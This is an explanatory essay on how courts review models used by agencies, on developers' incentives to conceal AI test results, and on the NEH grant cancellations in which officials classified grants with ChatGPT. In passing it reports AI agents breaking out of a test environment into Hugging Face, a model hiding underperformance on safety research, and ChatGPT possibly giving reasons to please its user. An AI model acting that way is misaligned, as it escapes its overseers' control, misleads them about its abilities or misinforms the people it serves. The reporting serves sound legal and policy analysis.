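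Environmentalists have used the same duty. In 2012 a federal appeals court ruled on EPA's approval of a later ozone plan for the San Joaquin Valley. EPA knew of a newer modelling tool and had data from it, but had considered neither. The judges called this arbitrary, according to *Court Rejects Weak Central Valley Air Pollution Plan* by Earthjustice, a public-interest law firm that represented the Sierra Club and a group of medical advocates. Local people can sometimes get a model corrected this way, though legal representation helps.

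Wagner and colleagues would keep the duty to defend models, but they want judges to check only whether an agency disclosed its assumptions, tried more than one model and invited a wide range of reviewers, and not to review the output. Wagner adds in undated slides, *The Challenges of Using Models in a Regulatory Environment*, that several models may be easier to defend than one, because an attack on a single assumption no longer defeats the whole analysis. EPA's estimate of the social cost of carbon used three damage functions, which protected it against attacks on any one of them but not against disputes over the discount rate.

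### Test results as evidence against a developer

An agency that hides a model's weaknesses risks losing the rule that relies on the model. A company that sells a language model usually doesn't face a similar risk, because it doesn't have to justify the model on a public record before selling it. The incentives that Wagner and colleagues describe should therefore lead developers to conceal more than agencies do, unless customers or the law penalize them for it.

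Publishing an unfavourable test result can also help someone sue the company. In many negligence cases, the injured party has to show that the harm was foreseeable. A company that has reported that its agents sometimes break out of a restricted environment would struggle to argue later that it could not have foreseen this. A company that never ran the test can try to plead ignorance, although a court may decide that it ought to have tested.

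On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). OpenAI had called the break-in a "warning shot", and METR had published an investigation of how the agents behaved. The state's lawyers would naturally look for evidence in both accounts. If that evidence helps them win, other developers may become more careful about what they write down.

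But the suit is weak evidence that publishing a bad test result gets a company sued. It concerns an attack on another organisation, and the attack might well have become known whatever OpenAI published. The suit is more direct evidence that running a dangerous test can create a legal risk. A company could respond to that risk by isolating its test systems better, which would be good, or by testing less.

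Developers do publish some unfavourable results. OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's hidden underperformance on safety research less than two weeks before California sued, and Anthropic published Apollo's advice against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4. Outsiders can't tell how typical these cases are, because they don't know what the companies left out.

### When a required test becomes a target

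A regulator could require every developer to run a certain test and publish the score. Developers would then have a reason to raise their scores by any means available, including some that don't improve the model.

Air pollution planning has a similar weakness. A state may lose federal highway money if it can't show with a model that its air will meet federal limits by the deadline. This gives planners a reason to prefer whichever defensible assumptions produce a passing forecast. Even if each assumption is reasonable, the forecast can be too optimistic if they all lower the predicted pollution.

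With language models, even honest testing can inflate a score if the developer runs the test often enough. Suppose the pass mark is 91 per cent on 1,000 questions, and a model's true success rate is 90 per cent. The standard error is about one percentage point, so the model has roughly a 16 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the developer makes 20 versions, all equally good and with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is

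1 − (1 − 0.16)²⁰ ≈ 0.97

The developer can then release that version with a genuine passing score, although it is no better than the others. In practice, versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the figure. A regulator can largely prevent the problem by retesting the chosen version on new questions or requiring developers to report every attempt.

Keeping the questions secret makes it harder to train a model on them, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the test. A regulator could use secret questions for a year or two, then publish and replace them. Critics could then check the old test without helping anyone pass the next one.

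### Protection for candid reports

Regulators can make candour less risky by reducing the penalties for violations that people report themselves. Since the 1970s, US pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it promptly, but the waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. EPA similarly reduces fines for companies that discover their own violations, disclose them quickly and correct them, though it can still recover any money they saved by breaking the law.

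A similar rule for language models could prevent plaintiffs from using a company's published test results to prove negligence, but let them use other evidence. But the test results may be the best evidence an injured person has. A company could also publish a damaging result, do nothing about it, and still be protected. The law would therefore have to make protection depend on fixing the problem or warning users, as protection under EPA's policy depends on correction.

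Confidential reporting, as in aviation, would be easier for companies to accept, but people commenting on an agency's rule couldn't read the reports.

Protection from lawsuits removes one reason to hide a bad result, but a company that expects the result to drive away customers will still prefer not to publish it. EPA admitted its PCB error after an opponent had found it and while a court was waiting for its answer. Developers would probably need similar pressure, such as a duty to report certain tests and a penalty for leaving out bad results.

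## When an agency's decision rests on a language model

If an agency has a language model sort 10,000 letters, it can explain why it trusted the model, but usually not what inside the model caused a particular letter to go in a particular pile. American law professors have argued for about ten years over whether that explanation would satisfy a court. In May 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled on a case in which officials had used ChatGPT to help choose which research grants to cancel.

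### Reasons for an answer and reasons for trusting it

Legal scholars distinguish first-order reasons, which support a particular output, from second-order reasons, which support the process that produced it. "This letter belongs under water quality because the writer complains about nitrates in a well" is a first-order reason. "The model's classification matched our staff's on 970 of 1,000 test letters" is a second-order reason, and it applies just as well to the letters the model gets wrong.

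Courts sometimes accept second-order reasons. The law professor Adrian Vermeule has called it "pathological" to demand first-order reasons when nobody can have them. In *Baltimore Gas*, for example, the agency couldn't know whether buried nuclear waste would leak, so it could only show that it had chosen its assumption sensibly.

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr applied similar reasoning to machine learning in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) and *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019). *Machine Rulemaking* (2025), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, summarises their case. They argue that an agency can tell a court what it built a model to predict, what data it used and how the model performed in tests. If those choices were reasonable, relying on the result is reasonable too. Courts have never insisted on examining an official's mental processes, and Coglianese and Lehr see no need for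 them to examine the inner workings of an algorithm.

Katherine Strandburg, in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019), pointed out that the law makes officials give reasons because their minds are opaque and prone to bias. An official who expects to explain a decision is likely to make it more carefully. Even so, she thought a description of a model's components, training data and test results might be enough for a court, so her position is closer to Coglianese and Lehr's than her title suggests.

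David Freeman Engstrom and Daniel Ho were more doubtful, arguing in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (2020) that lawsuits after the fact would not produce systematic scrutiny of these tools. They wanted agencies to set aside a random sample of cases for people to decide without the tool, so that anyone could compare the results.

The Harvard note accepts that second-order reasons will often satisfy the letter of the law, but argues that they can still fail to serve the law's purpose, which is to make decisions transparent, accountable and rational.

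### A whale model that a judge could follow

Coglianese and Lehr cite *Alaska v. Lubchenco* (2011) as evidence that judges can review complicated models. The state of Alaska had challenged a federal decision to list the beluga whales of Cook Inlet, near Anchorage, as endangered. The National Marine Fisheries Service had projected the whales' decline with a model whose parameters included growth rates and a "constant mortality effect", which stood for whales eaten by killer whales. Much simplified, such a model is

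Nₜ₊₁ = (1 + r) · Nₜ − k

where N is the number of belugas, r their growth rate and k the number that killer whales take each year. If k is one, killer whales take 0.3 per cent of a population of 350 each year, but 2 per cent of a population of 50. A judge can ask whether that assumption is sensible without knowing any advanced statistics. The court upheld the listing.

*Machine Rulemaking* draws the opposite lesson from the case. The judge could follow the model because each variable stood for something in the world. With machine learning, the note says, judges might have to decide which optimisation algorithm the agency should have used to train the model. That example is not very convincing. A challenger would have to show that the choice changed the result, as the Midwest Ozone Group failed to do with EPA's straight-line method, and the argument would then be about the result. The lack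 of variables that stand for something in the world is a more serious problem. Alaska's experts could propose a better value for k, but a network has no comparable variable for experts to correct.

### Three imaginary rules

The note tests its argument on three invented rules. In the first, the Securities and Exchange Commission trains a model to flag companies likely to break its rules. The model flags an unusual number of companies that lend out securities for short periods. The Commission's staff check old enforcement cases, find the same pattern, and write a rule requiring those companies to disclose more. The rule raises no new legal problem, because the staff can defend it without mentioning the model.

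In the second example, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) trains a model on reports of side effects and runs it on hypothetical drugs. The model predicts serious harm to children from oral drugs with a certain chemical structure and certain ingredients. Nobody knows why this combination would be dangerous, and past data don't confirm that it is. The FDA still requires extra testing of all such drugs, but its only reasons are second-order ones, based on how well the model has done in tests.

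Those reasons could be weak even if the model is highly accurate. Suppose that 2 per cent of drug types seriously harm children, and that the model classifies 95 per cent of both the harmful and the harmless types correctly. Out of 10,000 types, it flags 190 of the 200 harmful ones and 490 of the 9,800 harmless ones. Only 190 of its 680 warnings, or 28 per cent, are right. FDA could truthfully tell a court that its model was 95 per cent accurate, yet the prediction behind the rule would probably be wrong. A much better second-order question for the court to ask would be how often the model's warnings had proved correct.

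The note cites Amazon's attempt to build a model that would pick the best job applicants as proof that careful design doesn't guarantee sensible output. The model learned from CVs that came mostly from men, and it marked down any that contained the word "women's". Amazon's engineers tried to correct this but gave up because they couldn't be sure that the model wouldn't discriminate in some other way. The case is also an example of people finding a fault by checking a model's output, which is the purpose of second-order evidence.

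The note's argument about relevant factors is stronger. A statute may require FDA to consider three factors when it regulates a drug. The agency can give the model all three, but it can't easily tell whether the third affected the output, or whether the model used the three to infer a fourth factor that the agency isn't allowed to consider.

In the third rule, the Social Security Administration uses a model to deal with its backlog of disability claims. The model was trained on past decisions, and in tests it was as accurate as people on the claims where its confidence was highest. It approves claims it predicts are very likely to succeed and moves those it predicts are very unlikely to succeed to a slower queue. The model is part of the rule and keeps deciding claims after the court has finished its review.

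Defenders of the model can reply that agencies also give human officials wide discretion, and that nobody can guarantee how they will use it. According to the note, though, officials have managers, face appeals and know what disability benefits are for. A model might start to delay every claimant called Daniel, which no official acting in good faith would do, because it would be obvious that something had gone wrong.

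### Which of these arguments reach language models

Most of this literature concerns models that an agency trains itself for one job. One objection to such models is that nobody can explain in recognisable concepts how the inputs lead to the output. That objection applies at least as strongly to language models, but some of the other arguments have to change.

Coglianese and Lehr's defence is harder to use. It requires an agency to describe a model's design, training data and test results. An agency that rents a language model can usually describe only the test results and its own choices of prompt and procedure. A court might still find this sufficient for a narrow task, but the agency would have to rely almost entirely on the tests.

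Some machine-learning models evolve as people use them, but a language model normally changes only when its vendor replaces it. Using a fixed version therefore largely meets the note's further objection that machine-learning models evolve with use. The letters may still change, so the agency has to keep checking samples.

The note's claim that a model can't describe its reasoning is true of a model that outputs only a score. A language model will generate reasons on request, but they aren't reliable. Unreliable reasons could be worse than none, since a busy official may copy a plausible paragraph into the record.

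The example of Daniel is less persuasive for language models. A model trained on a vast amount of text has probably encountered the idea that a first name shouldn't affect a disability claim, and would probably give that answer if asked. But the question may never come up, because the model usually processes one claim at a time and can't detect a pattern across thousands.

Judges may also have less reason to defer. The note justifies the special deference in *Baltimore Gas* on the grounds that the agency was using its own expertise and that the question was truly uncertain. FDA's knowledge of drugs doesn't make it an expert on neural networks. And many of the tasks agencies would give a language model involve little uncertainty. If the Social Security Administration uses one to find the date of a claimant's last doctor's appointment, the right answer is in the file. Even though the technology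 may be at the frontiers of science, a court can reasonably expect the agency to have checked.

### A number without a record

In *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Coglianese gives his view of how much weight a chatbot's answer carries in court. He asked ChatGPT whether EPA should tighten its national limit for ozone. It recommended lowering the limit from 70 parts per billion to 60 and gave reasons. Other language models gave similar answers.

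Coglianese concludes that the head of EPA could not lawfully lower the limit based on that answer alone. EPA would need a record showing that it had reviewed the evidence on ozone and health, compared several possible limits, including the present one, and explained its choice. The Clean Air Act also requires EPA to consult an advisory committee. A chatbot's answer supplies none of this. The reasons in it may come from documents that EPA once published, but nobody at the agency has weighed them.

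He adds that EPA can't make up for this with second-order reasons. An agency can count how often a model sorts letters correctly, because there are thousands of letters. But EPA sets basically one national standard per pollutant, so it has no series of similar decisions in which to count errors. To validate the answer, officials would have to do the analysis they would have done without the chatbot.

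A language model could also write that analysis. If it produced a comparison of four possible limits, with calculations and references, EPA's scientists could check each step, as the staff did in the imaginary securities rule when they confirmed what the model had found. It would then matter little that nobody could explain how the model produced it. The danger is that an official settles on 60 first and then has the model write a justification. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because it was contrived, and language models make contrived reasons very easy to produce.

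Coglianese thinks that an agency may rely on an AI tool that it has properly validated, even for important decisions, as long as the agency remains responsible. He quotes *Sierra Club v. Costle*, a 1981 decision on EPA's modelling of power plants, in which the D.C. Circuit said that responsibility for policy must remain "with the agency rather than the computer". He also says that deliberately refusing to use a tool that has proved better than people would almost certainly be arbitrary. That goes further than the case law, since *Midwest Ozone* left the choice of method to EPA, and the 2012 ruling on the San Joaquin Valley faulted the agency for not considering a newer tool. An agency might therefore have to explain why it had rejected a better tool, but it probably wouldn't have to use it.

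### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities is a federal agency that pays for research, archives and museum projects. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several writers sued. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), Judge Colleen McMahon described in detail how officials had chosen which grants to cancel.

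Two men in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, ran the process. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit President Trump had created to cut spending, and neither had experience awarding grants or judging scholarship. The president had ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI). The Endowment's staff had already rated its grants by their connection with DEI and similar subjects. Fox then used ChatGPT to look for more such grants among those the staff had marked "not applicable".

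Fox pasted the short description of each grant from a spreadsheet into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and explain the answer in under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. He and Cavanaugh never read the grant applications.

ChatGPT's answer was yes for a project to digitise recordings of Boston Pops concerts, on the grounds that sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promotes diversity. The answer was also yes for the repair of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, a new edition of ancient Roman laws, and a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes. It was yes for discussions about Chinese American veterans, but no for a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would read war literature.

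McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred what Fox wanted and supplied reasons to please him. That is possible, but the prompt alone may explain the results. Almost any project in the humanities relates "at all" to culture or identity, and a person answering the same question in 120 characters might have done little better. Nobody seems to have tested whether a different wording would have changed the results.

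Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations into the lists he used to choose grants for cancellation. The Endowment's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, didn't know where the explanations had come from. He asked DOGE to spare the grants whose explanations showed no connection with DEI, and Fox and Cavanaugh refused. McMahon counted 1,057 grants that DOGE cancelled because it had labelled them as DEI. The government could not name a case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT and kept the grant.

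The government argued that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", and that once officials adopt its classifications, those classifications are the government's own. This is probably the part of the ruling that matters most for other agencies, because it means an agency can't blame the vendor's model for a decision, even if the agency had no way of knowing how the model would behave.

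### What the court decided

McMahon gave three grounds for the ruling other than arbitrariness, which some press reports said was the deciding issue. The cancellations violated the First Amendment, because the government had punished people for the views it saw in their work. They violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because the government had used race, religion, sex and similar characteristics to choose which grants to cancel. DOGE also had no legal power to cancel the grants. The Authors Guild quotes her finding that "Congress conferred no authority on DOGE".

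The plaintiffs had also argued that the cancellations were arbitrary and capricious. When McMahon granted temporary relief in 2025, she found that they were likely to win under the Administrative Procedure Act, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. But that finding depended on the First Amendment violation, and she made it before the details about ChatGPT came out.

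In 2026 the judge left the claim undecided. Two emergency orders from the Supreme Court had suggested that challenges of this kind to cancelled grants might belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government. The plaintiffs had already won everything they could get on other grounds, so she chose to wait for a full ruling from the Supreme Court. The case is therefore not a precedent on whether relying on a language model is arbitrary.

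The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, is now considering the equal-protection question, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. This must be a challenge to the 2026 judgment, because nobody had yet made the equal-protection claim when one group of plaintiffs appealed against an earlier ruling in August 2025.

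### What a careful agency could have done

If a court had reviewed the process for arbitrariness, the government would have had trouble with almost every standard that agencies have learned to meet with older models. The table compares what DOGE did with what a careful agency could do if it had a lawful reason to sort grants by subject.

| Standard | What DOGE did | What a careful agency could do |
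|---|---|---|
| Documentation | The government's first record had 27 documents and did not mention ChatGPT | Put the prompt, model version, inputs and answers in the record |
| Stated purpose | Asked about a term it had not defined | Define the subject and say what will depend on the answer |
| Suitable inputs | Supplied a short description of each grant | Supply the application, or show that the description is enough |
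| Comparison with known answers | Made no meaningful check of the answers | Have specialists label a sample without seeing the model's answers |
| Sensitivity | Used one standard prompt | Try several wordings and read the grants whose label changes |
| Independent challenge | Overruled the acting chairman | Let someone with knowledge of the field remove grants from the list |
| Answering criticism | Cancelled at once, without the usual notice | Let each recipient respond before the decision takes effect |

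The failure to document was especially serious because it nearly hid all the other failures. McMahon ordered the government to search again, and it produced about 3,700 more documents, which revealed the prompt and the lists. If an agency leaves a language model out of its record, a later search may still reveal that the agency used one.

An agency could take every step in the last column at modest cost. Specialists could label 200 grants in a few days, and they would surely have noticed the Boston Pops grant. Staff could also have removed the words "Chinese American" from the description of the Chinese American veterans' project and asked the model again. Comparing the two veterans' projects doesn't prove that ethnicity changed the answer, because the projects differed in other ways too, but this test would have come close to proving it.

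Validation can show that a model answers a question well, but it can't make it lawful for an agency to ask that question, so it would not have made the cancellations lawful. A perfectly accurate model would have spared the Roman laws and the colonial house, but it would still have picked out a study of the boarding schools to which the government sent Native American children. McMahon said that what mattered was DOGE's attempt to single out disfavoured ideas, whether or not its labels made sense.

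### Other uses in government

DOGE used a similar method at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers. DOGE staff asked a language model to identify contracts that did not directly support patient care, and considered those contracts for cancellation. The Regulatory Review reports that they apparently included contracts for critical safety equipment. The employee who wrote the code later said, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says."

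Agencies have also begun to use language models on rules themselves. In July 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that DOGE had built a tool to search about 200,000 federal regulations for those the law no longer required. The housing department had already used it on more than 1,000 sections of its regulations, and an employee there said it had made several errors. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft new rules.

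These two uses carry different legal risks. When a model only drafts the text of a rule that officials have already thought through, its role is close to a junior lawyer's, and a court can judge the written reasons. But a model that decides which rules the law no longer requires is interpreting statutes, and after *Loper Bright*, an agency would gain little by showing a court that its model usually interprets them correctly.

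No American court appears to have decided yet whether a rule that rests on a language model's output is arbitrary and capricious.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would affect a different kind of case, in which someone offers machine-generated evidence in court without an expert witness to support it. The evidence would have to meet the standard for expert testimony, which requires enough data, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. On the judiciary's usual timetable, the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

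The proposal would rarely matter when a court reviews a regulation, because the judges don't decide which parts of the agency's record to admit as evidence. It could matter at a trial. If EPA sued a company and offered a language model's summary of 50,000 internal emails, the judge would have to ask how EPA knew the summary was reliable. EPA could avoid the new rule by calling an expert, but the expert would have to meet the same standard.

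### Checking after the decision

*Machine Rulemaking* proposes delaying some of the scrutiny until after a rule takes effect, because absurd results are much easier to notice than to predict. Agencies would publish yearly reports on the models they use, with error rates, statistics on the decisions and any strange results. The public could then challenge an agency's choice to keep using a model, and the court would consider the reports as well as the original record.

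Courts already consider later evidence occasionally, as the D.C. Circuit did in 2004 when the dispute over EPA's growth rates returned. But the judges were reviewing a new explanation from EPA, and normally they would have kept to the original record.

The proposal suits the disability rule fairly well, because the model makes the same kind of decision many times. Even there, the agency can't report an error rate unless it knows the right answers. People eventually decide the claims in the slow queue, so the agency will discover the model's mistakes there, but nobody looks again at the claims the model approves. The agency would have to set aside a random sample of those for people to decide, much as Engstrom and Ho suggested. If it sampled 1,000 approved claims a year, it could probably detect a rise in wrongful approvals from 2 to 4 per cent, since the standard error of the difference is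 about 0.8 points. It would learn almost nothing about a group that made up 1 per cent of claimants, because the sample would contain only about ten of them.

The note says that yearly reports would reveal a model that had started to delay people called Daniel, but they would do so only if someone broke down the figures by first name, which nobody would think to do. Publishing the individual decisions would be better, because outsiders could then look for patterns themselves, but disability files contain medical details that the agency has to protect.

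A yearly report on a language model may also come too late. If the vendor changes the model in February, a report the following January will cover eleven months of decisions that rested on an untested version. A duty to test and report whenever the version changes would reveal problems sooner.

The imaginary drug rule could later produce very good evidence, because it requires extra tests that will show whether these drugs harm children. But if companies respond by dropping the drugs, no one will run the tests, and the model's prediction will never be checked.

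Congress could create the new duties by law, though that is unlikely, according to the note. Without a new law, people could use the comment period to ask an agency to promise regular reports, and the agency would have to give a reason for refusing. They could also petition the agency to repeal a rule whose model had gone wrong, and sue if it refused. But courts are extremely deferential when they review such refusals, and if the model's problems were serious enough for a lawsuit to succeed, the agency would probably have stopped using it already.

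Later checks help least with decisions that an agency makes only once. EPA can't learn from a series of ozone limits, and DOGE cancelled the humanities grants within three days. McMahon's temporary order in 2025 suspended the cancellations but did not require the government to pay. She gave her final judgment thirteen months after the cancellations. By then, the period that several of the writers' grants were meant to cover had ended.
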